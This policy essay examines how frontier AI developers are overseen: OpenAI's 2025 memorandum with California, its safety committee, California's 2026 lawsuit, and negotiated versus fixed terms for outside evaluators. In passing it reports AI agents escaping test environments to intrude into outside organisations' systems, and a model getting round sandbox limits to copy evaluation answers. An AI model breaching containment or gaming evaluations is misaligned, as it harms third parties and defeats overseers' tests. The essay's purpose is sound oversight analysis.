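OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its for-profit business later developed under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that nonprofit status had made it difficult to raise capital and that the change should clear the way for a stock market listing (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

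Both attorneys general had authority over charities. The California attorney general supervises charitable trusts and the assets they hold in the state. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review lasting more than a year, for which Attorney General Kathy Jennings hired independent counsel and a financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced a new plan under which the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would keep control of it.

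Bonta and OpenAI set out their agreement in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page document dated 27 October that, unlike the evaluators' contracts, is public in full. In return for a series of commitments from OpenAI, the attorney general "shall not object to the Recapitalization". Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day, on the basis of similar commitments. A campaign called Not For Private Gain later compared the two documents and found counterparts in the Delaware statement for eighteen of California's twenty concessions. The other two concern OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

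The headquarters clause is the first numbered commitment in the memorandum. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured it, along with commitments on safety and the protection of charitable assets. There is no evidence that he gave up a safety term to get it. But a negotiator with several goals can trade one for another, and a safety standard written for every developer would be unlikely to include a headquarters requirement.

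### The power to halt a release

Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had to keep the committee within the nonprofit and give it a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

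None of the evaluators' contracts includes a power as strong. But the power belongs to a part of OpenAI, and neither attorney general can halt a release directly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors would then be breaching their duties.

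A second term requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, so they may not weigh shareholders' profits. This is a real change from an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain describes it as the most important of the concessions.

A breach is also very hard to prove. The mission is broader than safety, so a director could honestly believe that releasing a risky model early would benefit humanity. OpenAI's leaders have made a similar argument. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". An attorney general would need evidence that the directors had weighed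 profits, which they would be unlikely to record in the minutes.

The exact limits of the committee's powers are also unclear. The memorandum defines them partly by a board resolution of September 2024 and partly by "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and Not For Private Gain noted that the resolution is not public. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract that creates the approval right, so he can check it even though the public can't.

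The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but at the time of the restructuring every other director of the nonprofit did. Shareholders, as well as the nonprofit, can remove company directors, by a two-thirds vote and up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum's wording reflects this, giving the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. The nonprofit also received 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

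### Notice, meetings and remedies

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in its rights over the company, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the nonprofit for them. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year.

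These terms suit the supervision of a charity better than the oversight of AI models. The deadline and the paid experts apply to corporate transactions. No paragraph requires OpenAI to report a safety incident by a certain date or lets the state's experts test a model. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", and the state could argue that this covers agents escaping from a test. OpenAI could answer that the sentence is about preparing for the scheduled meetings.

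The memorandum is most precise about corporate control and looser about safety. For example, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can terminate the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fine and no deadline for correcting a breach. The attorney general's strongest leverage was the threat of objecting to the restructuring, which he gave up in exchange for the commitments. However, his consent depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If OpenAI had misled him, he might be able to reopen the agreement, although unwinding the restructuring after investors had relied on it would be difficult.

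EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than fifty labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. To change the terms, Bonta needed either OpenAI's agreement or grounds for going to court.

### The first year

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of all twenty commitments. The reviewers, from the groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence.

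| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | 5 | California headquarters; nonprofit control over the company; unchanged mission; publication of OpenAI's charter; the committee's power to require safeguards |
| **Presumed compliant** | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets; nonprofit approval of major corporate changes; the committee's approval right; the chair's separate role and access to company board meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21-day notice; annual training for directors |
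| **Partially compliant** | 1 | Measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| **Potentially noncompliant** | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors on the company's board |
| **Compliance uncertain** | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| **To be determined** | 2 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; an annual public report |

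The largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means the reviewers had seen no sign of a breach. They did not know, for instance, how often the required meetings took place or what participants discussed.

The evidence on the committee's power to delay releases is better, and it became public only because Musk sued. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had held up others by asking for more data, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best sign that the committee affects what OpenAI does. It is less clear that the memorandum is responsible, because the committee already had this authority before October 2025. The review found no details of when or why the committee had used it.

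The review's most serious charge is that the Hugging Face attack was probably foreseeable. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the cyber evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved in the incident. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule.

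These facts are good evidence of poor judgement, but much weaker evidence that anyone broke the rule, because the rule binds the directors and the public record describes decisions by employees. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors or the committee heard about the earlier escapes, or whether anyone took shareholders' interests into account.

The committee may have lacked the capacity to notice. Its members are part-time, and the reviewers found no public evidence of any staff assigned to help them oversee the company. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to the people and resources it "reasonably requires", and in a dispute the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable. The board could therefore have insisted on staff for the committee, but most of its members also sat on the company board that would have received the request.

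OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding commitments. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* judged that this met the minimum requirement but not the intent, since only two of the eleven directors now sit outside the company's board. The fixed number and date made this commitment easy to check, but also made it clear to OpenAI what the minimum was.

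Not For Private Gain also compared two of OpenAI's safety policies. The older Preparedness Framework provides for working with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and an EU code of practice, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI seems to have promised less about outside evaluators in the newer policy, which it can face financial penalties under SB 53 for breaking.

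### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its embedded assessments. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each. The complaint's introductory summary of the state's case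 doesn't mention the memorandum. The state could still use it as evidence of, for example, what OpenAI had promised about safety, but neither claim requires it.

In its first claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In its second, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers a large part of the community and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the memorandum relies on to oversee the company, is one of the two named defendants.

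The state probably had good reasons not to rely on the memorandum. A claim under the mission-only rule would have to establish what the directors were thinking, while a claim about misleading statements can start by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what happened in July. The memorandum also contains no promise to keep agents inside a test environment, so the attack could have happened without OpenAI breaking any of its commitments.

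The remedies are better as well. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties might be trivial. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a violation. In either case, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to safety than the penalties.

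California Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly points out that the company reported losses of control, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

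Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, the Los Angeles Times reported, although IBTimes UK dates a subpoena to October. The state complains that it learned very little from its subpoenas, which it says OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlighted the related charge that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

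If that is accurate, METR and Redwood saw more of the evidence by invitation in August than the state obtained with a subpoena. OpenAI had reason to share more with the researchers, because it could redact their report and they could not punish it, whereas anything it gave Attorney General Bonta might be used against it in court. An authority's legal powers can thus make a company less forthcoming at first. But those powers also let Bonta ask a judge to order changes, while METR could only ask for more when it found gaps in the transcripts.

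OpenAI disputes the state's account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said it would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

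The state has not tried to enforce the memorandum, so the lawsuit is not evidence that it is unenforceable. As the lawsuit shows, the state was able to act after Hugging Face because of laws that already applied to every business in California, and the memorandum left that ability intact. Under one of its last clauses, the agreement does not determine either side's rights in any other litigation, "as to which each Party reserves all rights". Without this clause, OpenAI might have argued that the state had already settled its safety concerns in 2025.

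## The case for negotiating conditions one by one

Much of what outsiders have learned from inside AI developers came through agreements that the developers could have refused, rather than through lawsuits like California's. The developers' industry body and some scholars of regulation defend setting safety conditions by negotiation. The case for it has four parts: the science of evaluation is too young to fix in rules, developers and their models differ, bargaining reveals information that rule-makers lack, and developers can agree to give overseers access that no law yet requires.

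### Young science and unlike models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the first two arguments. The Forum, whose members are companies that develop advanced AI models, published the report eleven months before the Hugging Face attack. No agreed standards existed, so the report describes what its members do or have considered doing.

According to the Forum, evaluation methods are still changing along with the models, and few organisations can evaluate models rigorously and securely. Without technical standards, assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Even a well-designed test can measure the wrong thing. A test about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to help build a weapon, and a hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving more than real offensive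 skill. If a law required one of these tests, every developer would have to keep running it even after researchers had found the flaw.

This is a good reason not to fix the content of tests, but a much weaker reason to negotiate the other terms. Better evaluation science isn't needed to decide whether an evaluator may tell readers that a developer removed a passage, or whether an engineer may speak to an evaluator in private.

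Assessments with different purposes need different kinds of access. The Forum distinguishes three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests; checking the developer's claims by other methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards; and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Someone repeating a test needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Someone attacking the safeguards needs a model with representative safeguards in place, whereas someone measuring the underlying abilities may need a version with little safety training. A law that gave every evaluator "the final model" would meet only some of these needs.

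The Forum also thinks the depth of an assessment should depend on risk. A targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near a threshold may need independent methods as well.

More contentiously, the Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to show that they can protect sensitive material before they get it. That is sensible for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them would have the model. But the developer usually decides what the minimum is, and the minimum needed to answer an agreed question may be too little to reveal a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

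The Forum lists accreditation for assessors, standard ways of conducting and reporting assessments, and clearer guidelines on access as work still to do, and it does not present this arrangement as permanent. Its case for negotiation therefore depends largely on the current state of the science and gets weaker as the science matures.

### What bargaining brings out

A rule-maker who sets one level of access for everyone has to estimate how much it will burden each developer. The developers know far more about this, but they have a reason to exaggerate when a regulator asks, and they give up nothing by claiming, for example, that a log is too sensitive to share.

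Bargaining can test a developer's claim that its records are sensitive. Suppose an evaluator offers a developer a choice between twenty days of testing with summaries of the model's reasoning and five days with the full records. The developer has said that the records are extremely sensitive, but it chooses the five days. The evaluator now knows that the developer minds a delay more than sharing the records, and can ask for them again next time. A regulator reading the developer's written comments would have learned much less.

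The method works only if the evaluator can hold out for one of the two packages, which is difficult for a private evaluator. Also, only the people who made the bargain learn from it, so if their contract is confidential, the next evaluator has to discover the same thing again.

An overseer can also learn what to ask for by working with the developer, as METR and Redwood did when they noticed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts. A legislature probably could not have known in advance to require the missing transcripts.

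### Access by consent

The fourth and most practical argument is that overseers can negotiate access without waiting for a statute. If CAISI and METR had waited for one, CAISI would have tested no unreleased models and METR would not have employee-like access to Anthropic. Developers can also be more candid when they agree to oversight than when they are compelled to accept it, as OpenAI's different treatment of METR and the California attorney general suggests.

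US health policy offers a parallel. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Governance by Consent in Health Policy?* (2026) describes a series of agreements that the Trump administration negotiated and announced. Drug manufacturers reached "voluntary" agreements on prices, and large insurers pledged to reform prior authorisation, which makes patients wait for an insurer's approval before treatment.

The same article also includes hospitals that withdrew gender-affirming care because the executive branch had threatened their funding. Such consent depends heavily on what the government can do to a party that refuses. AI developers have not faced the same threat, but fear of new laws may explain some of their cooperation. If so, negotiation works partly because legislation remains possible, and developers might be less willing to agree to conditions if a government ruled it out for good.

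### Agreements as the normal form of regulation

Some scholars go further and doubt that fixed conditions were ever a real alternative. In *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Sharon Yadin argued that agreements between regulators and companies are "the dominant paradigm of regulation" and not just one tool among several. She finds them before, during and after rulemaking, and in supervision and enforcement.

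Yadin uses car safety as an example of a field that looks strict. Carmakers face binding technical requirements and criminal penalties, but she says these are based on earlier agreements between the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the industry's associations. She also cites the settlements Meta reached over the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta agreed to review the privacy of every new product, run a data security programme and create an independent privacy committee on its board. The law behind the settlements was mostly a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in Yadin's view the settlements essentially rewrote it for the largest social media platform. For AI, she cites the commitments the Biden administration negotiated with leading companies, including Google and OpenAI.

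She concludes that the choice between strict rules and softer tools matters less than most scholars assume, because companies can negotiate the content of either. If the same holds for AI, developers would help write any fixed condition, then bargain over how a regulator supervises it and what happens after a breach.

Yadin's examples show that bargaining is common in regulation, but not that each company should have its own conditions. The carmakers may have negotiated their safety rules, but the rules then applied to the whole industry, which makes them fixed conditions. The Biden administration also sought its commitments from a group of companies. Only Meta negotiated terms of its own, and it did so with a regulator that could already enforce a law against it. The California memorandum also involved a regulator with that power, but Transluce's contract with OpenAI did not.

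Yadin concedes in her essay in *The Regulatory Review* that regulators do not negotiate everything with every company, and that the type of rule can still matter, for example to a regulator's reputation for firmness. In *Regulation Through Agreement*, a conference paper on the same theory, she also notes that the agreements are often hidden from the public.

### What rules and negotiations cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses economics to work out when case-by-case decisions are worth the effort. He compares rules with standards, which are much like the principles that Schuett and colleagues describe. A rule usually takes more work to create because someone has to settle the details in advance, while a standard takes more work to use because each person has to figure out what it requires and a court later has to do so again. The more often people use a law, the more it makes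 sense to do that work once by writing a rule.

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards has to be adapted to contracts between developers and evaluators, which he was not writing about. A precise negotiated condition is like a rule in that the developer knows what it must do before it acts, but like a standard in that someone has to work out its content each time. The adapted comparison is between writing one condition for everybody and writing a new one for each agreement.

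Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed condition takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit each time a developer and an overseer use it, while negotiating a condition takes 10 units each time. For *n* agreements, the fixed condition takes 100 + *n* units and negotiation takes 10*n*. Negotiation therefore takes less work for up to eleven agreements, where the totals are 110 and 111. From twelve agreements on, the fixed condition takes less, starting at 112 units compared with 120.

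Because the science is young, a fixed condition may not last long. If the rule-maker has to rewrite it every year, the rule-maker spends the 100 again each time, and the fixed condition saves resources only if there are at least twelve agreements a year. If the text lasts three years, four agreements a year are enough.

According to the argument from differences, a fixed condition also has a cost for poor fit. If it wastes another 5 per use on tests that don't suit the model, it is cheaper than a negotiated one only from the 26th agreement. Other changes to the numbers raise or lower this threshold.

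| Assumption | Fixed condition is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12th agreement |
| Each negotiation costs 20 | 6th agreement |
| Each negotiation costs 5, because the parties reuse an earlier contract | 26th agreement |
| Poor fit adds 5 to each use of the fixed condition | 26th agreement |
| Poor fit adds 9 to each use of the fixed condition | Never |
| Weak negotiated terms cause harm of 10 to the public per agreement | 6th agreement |

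Anthropic and OpenAI had seven arrangements with outside evaluators by mid-November 2026. Under the original numbers, negotiating those seven cost less than writing a fixed condition, but not if each negotiation costs 20. Nobody has published the true costs. The small number of leading developers does favour negotiation. A speed limit governs millions of drivers, which justifies spending a long time writing it, whereas only six companies signed the White House Accord. However, each company keeps releasing models, and every new assessment may need another agreement.

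Supporters of negotiation have most reason to worry about the last row of the table. A developer and an evaluator both notice the hours they spend on a contract, but neither bears most of the harm if the contract is too weak to catch a dangerous model. They could easily settle on terms that save them time but put everyone else at greater risk.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A contract that promises "reasonable access" makes this difficult. After paying to negotiate it, the parties will have to pay again to argue about what it means.

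### When the contract is silent

The cost comparison assumes that the parties know what they need when they sign. Oliver Hart and John Moore, economists who helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts, assumed instead that the parties can't foresee every event and may be unable to describe even a foreseeable one precisely enough for a court to enforce the clause. Eventually something happens that the contract doesn't cover, and the parties have to bargain again.

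When the contract doesn't cover a situation, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. Economists call this right residual control, and it normally belongs to whoever owns the asset. Who holds it affects how people behave from the start. In a standard example, a supplier builds a machine that makes parts for only one customer. Once the supplier has paid for the machine, the customer can demand a lower price, because the machine is worth little to anybody else. A supplier who expects this may build a cheaper, general-purpose machine, even though both sides would have gained from the specialised one.

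An evaluator can end up in the supplier's position. Suppose it spends a month building tests for a developer's internal training system, and the developer then declines to share the next checkpoint. The evaluator can't use those tests anywhere else. If it expects such a refusal, it will probably bring general tests that work at any company, and these are less likely to find a fault specific to the developer's system.

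The developer owns the models, the records and the building, so it has residual control unless the contract says otherwise. This is why OpenAI could decide whether to invite METR and Redwood back, and why it still decides whether Transluce gets more material, even though Transluce has the right to publish refusals.

Supporters of negotiation can fairly reply that fixed conditions are also incomplete and take longer to amend. But being able to amend a contract quickly helps the evaluator only if the developer has some reason to agree to the change.

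If the theory is right, negotiators should spend less effort on listing every document and more on settling who decides about the documents they forgot. For example, a contract could give the evaluator any record relevant to its question unless the developer objects in writing within three days, with an outside arbitrator ruling on objections. It could also extend the assessment automatically if the records are incomplete. Clauses like these would keep the flexibility of a negotiated agreement without letting the developer decide every case the contract didn't foresee.

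The regulation of American utilities offers a precedent for agreements that the parties adjust as they go. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* discusses Priest's history of that regulation. Priest compared the dealings between utilities and their regulators to a relational contract, in which the parties make frequent adjustments within a long-term framework. Cities first granted franchises to utility companies under individual agreements, which they amended over the years. States ultimately replaced those agreements with public utility commissions, so the precedent supports negotiation more as a starting point than as a lasting arrangement.

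### Negotiated rulemaking in US agencies

Supporters of negotiation often say it saves time and prevents later conflict. US federal agencies have tested something close to this claim since the 1980s through negotiated rulemaking. Before proposing a rule, an agency convenes a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to try to agree on a text. The agency usually proposes the agreed text and then invites public comment, as it does for other rules. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996.

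Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked whether negotiated rulemaking had worked. He searched the government's official journal for every negotiated rulemaking that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996 and found 67. The agencies had abandoned 13 and were still working on 19. The other 35 had produced final rules, which made up 0.07 percent of all the agencies' final rules since 1983. These took an average of 835 days from announcement to final rule. The fastest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years.

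Coglianese needed ordinary rules for comparison to find out whether negotiation saved time. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had earlier timed 150 of the more substantial rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that four negotiated ones took eleven months less on average. Coglianese looked at all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had completed, then added three unfinished ones, treating them as if the agency had issued them at the end of 1996.

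| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| All rules timed by Kerwin and Furlong | 1,108 | 872 |
| Four negotiated rules, timed by Kerwin and Furlong | 778 | 868 |
| Twelve negotiated rules, timed by Coglianese | 1,013 | 777 |
| Fifteen negotiated rules, including three unfinished | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The time saved by negotiation fell from eleven months to about three, and the saving disappeared once Coglianese included the unfinished rules. Even the three-month saving may not be real, because he counted from the public announcement, whereas Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that also recorded the preparation beforehand. For the four rules that both studies timed, his average was more than four months shorter than theirs. An early EPA report also found that the agency's negotiators spent far more working time on negotiated rules than they ordinarily would on a single rule.

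The results on conflict were worse. Opponents challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). These figures don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but the sample is too small to prove that negotiation causes them. If each of the 12 rules had a one in four chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would still occur about 5 percent of the time. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can give people more things to fight about.

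Philip Harter, a lawyer who had long advocated the procedure, objected to both findings. He pointed out that one rule, on chemical leaks, had to wait while Congress amended the Clean Air Act, a delay unrelated to the negotiation. He also argued that Coglianese had ignored differences between lawsuits, and that negotiated rules were better anyway. Coglianese rejected all of these criticisms in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) and said that Harter had offered no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. Coglianese had already answered the point about Congress in 1997, noting that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

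Harter has a point about the lawsuits, since counting them gives a technical complaint the same weight as an attack on the whole rule. Coglianese had also warned that a lawsuit alone does not show that the process failed. He checked whether the EPA had chosen unusually difficult rules to negotiate and did not find such a bias. Participants in negotiated rulemakings were not much happier than those in ordinary ones. In interviews by Kerwin and Laura Langbein, 85 percent of participants in negotiated rulemakings said the benefits at least equalled the costs, against 76 percent in ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the procedure has had support from both political parties, but questions remain about whether it saves time or reduces litigation.

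How far this evidence applies to AI contracts is uncertain. The agencies' committees brought together many groups to write one rule for a whole class, while an evaluator and a developer write terms only for themselves. Two parties should reach agreement faster, and they seem to have done so. The quickest negotiated rule took about six months, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI announced their arrangements within seven weeks of the White House Accord, though some of the work had begun earlier.

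The argument that negotiation reduces conflict is harder to apply to AI agreements. People who disliked a negotiated EPA rule could go to court, but members of the public normally have no similar right to challenge a private contract between OpenAI and Apollo. A lack of lawsuits over such contracts would therefore not show that anyone outside the negotiations was satisfied.

The agencies also negotiated under better conditions. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), Harter's design included an impartial mediator and required the consent of all participants unless they agreed otherwise. The agency's negotiator could tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. A company that refused to compromise therefore had to expect a rule anyway, whereas a developer that refuses an evaluator's terms can usually proceed without an evaluator.

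## The case for fixed conditions

Supporters of fixed conditions want AI developers to expect a rule even if they leave negotiations, just as a company that walked out of the EPA's talks could. They argue that rivals should work under the same terms, that readers should be able to compare the results, and that courts should be able to enforce developers' obligations. Above all, they want a standard that companies can't bargain down while racing each other to release.

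### Why competition weakens voluntary terms

Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to give an evaluator enough time for a thorough test. In this invented example, each thorough test is worth 3 to each company because it makes an accident that would damage the whole industry less likely. But a company that tests thoroughly while its rival tests briefly loses 5 in sales to the rival. The table shows what one company gets in each case.

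| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests thoroughly** | 6 | −2 |
| **Company tests briefly** | 8 | 0 |

The company is better off testing briefly, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both test briefly and end up with 0 when they could have had 6. A law that makes both test thoroughly gets them to 6 without either having to trust the other.

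This would explain why a company might sincerely support a law and still offer evaluators little voluntarily. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in September 2026. Two months later, it gave METR access to a single training run. OpenAI may also have supported the bill because it would replace varying state rules with one national standard.

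The argument depends on how much business a careful company loses. If a company lost only 2 in sales by being the only one to test thoroughly, it would do better to do so regardless of its rival's choice, and no law would be needed. The law also has to cover every serious rival, because a competitor outside it can still test briefly and earn the 8.

### Comparing results and enforcing duties

A report of no problems is reassuring only if readers know how hard the evaluator looked. A press release could describe a clean result after four days of testing in the same way as one after 20. But if an evaluator has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw on each day of testing, it has about a 19 percent chance of finding it within four days and a 64 percent chance within 20.

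Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each of its assessors. Some differences are reasonable, since Apollo and Goodfire are studying different things. But nobody will be able to use their reports to judge whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's. To make that comparison, evaluators would need to ask both companies the same questions, with the same access and similar time.

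Contracts are harder to enforce than laws. Normally only the parties can sue over a contract, and a developer would probably not invite back an evaluator that sued over a missing day of testing. An attorney general can enforce a law without depending on the developer's invitation.

A law can also require a company to disclose what it would prefer to hide. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet about last summer's intrusions, no independent institution would have discovered them or could have required disclosure. This is slightly overstated for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic found three intrusions by its models when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected companies learned of them from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων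 για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

### The evaluators' open letter

Many of the people who negotiate with developers have asked for fixed conditions themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by mid-October, Reuters reported. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation at every frontier AI company:

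1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
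4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement with OpenAI that fell short of the letter's conditions on access and publication. Steinhardt may well have thought that partial access was better than none, and he was probably right. But his case supports the letter's closing request that such conditions be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", because even an evaluator whose chief executive had publicly endorsed minimum conditions accepted weaker ones when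 the alternative was no access.

A legislature could enact the letter's ban on payments that depend on findings almost as written, but much of the rest would need work. "Meaningfully independent" is a principle, and the letter doesn't specify how long the "time-limited" redaction process may take. If a law allowed 90 days, the developer might have replaced the model before anyone read the report.

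### The scientists' call for containment standards

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published another open letter, about how developers contain models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories want such models to start out air-gapped (disconnected from external networks) and subject to independent oversight. They also want an international body to set industry-wide containment standards and to keep, and eventually publish, a registry of significant incidents. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough.

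Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) describes a letter proposing a body to which developers would have to report containment failures. The letter has no legal force, and the body doesn't yet exist. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the idea to aviation, where the whole industry learns from each accident. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

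The letter's best argument is that so many companies made similar mistakes. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists intrusions into outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. InfoCom adds Moonshot AI, whose model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment and copied the answers to an evaluation from the code-sharing site GitHub. Overseers who negotiated containment separately with these five developers would have to solve much the same problem five times.

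Containment also largely avoids the objection that the science is too young, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has a network connection without knowing how to measure deception. The condition becomes vaguer when a developer has a good reason to connect a model. The scientists say the developer should then weigh what it lets the model do against how hard the model's behaviour is to predict, and two competent engineers could weigh these differently.

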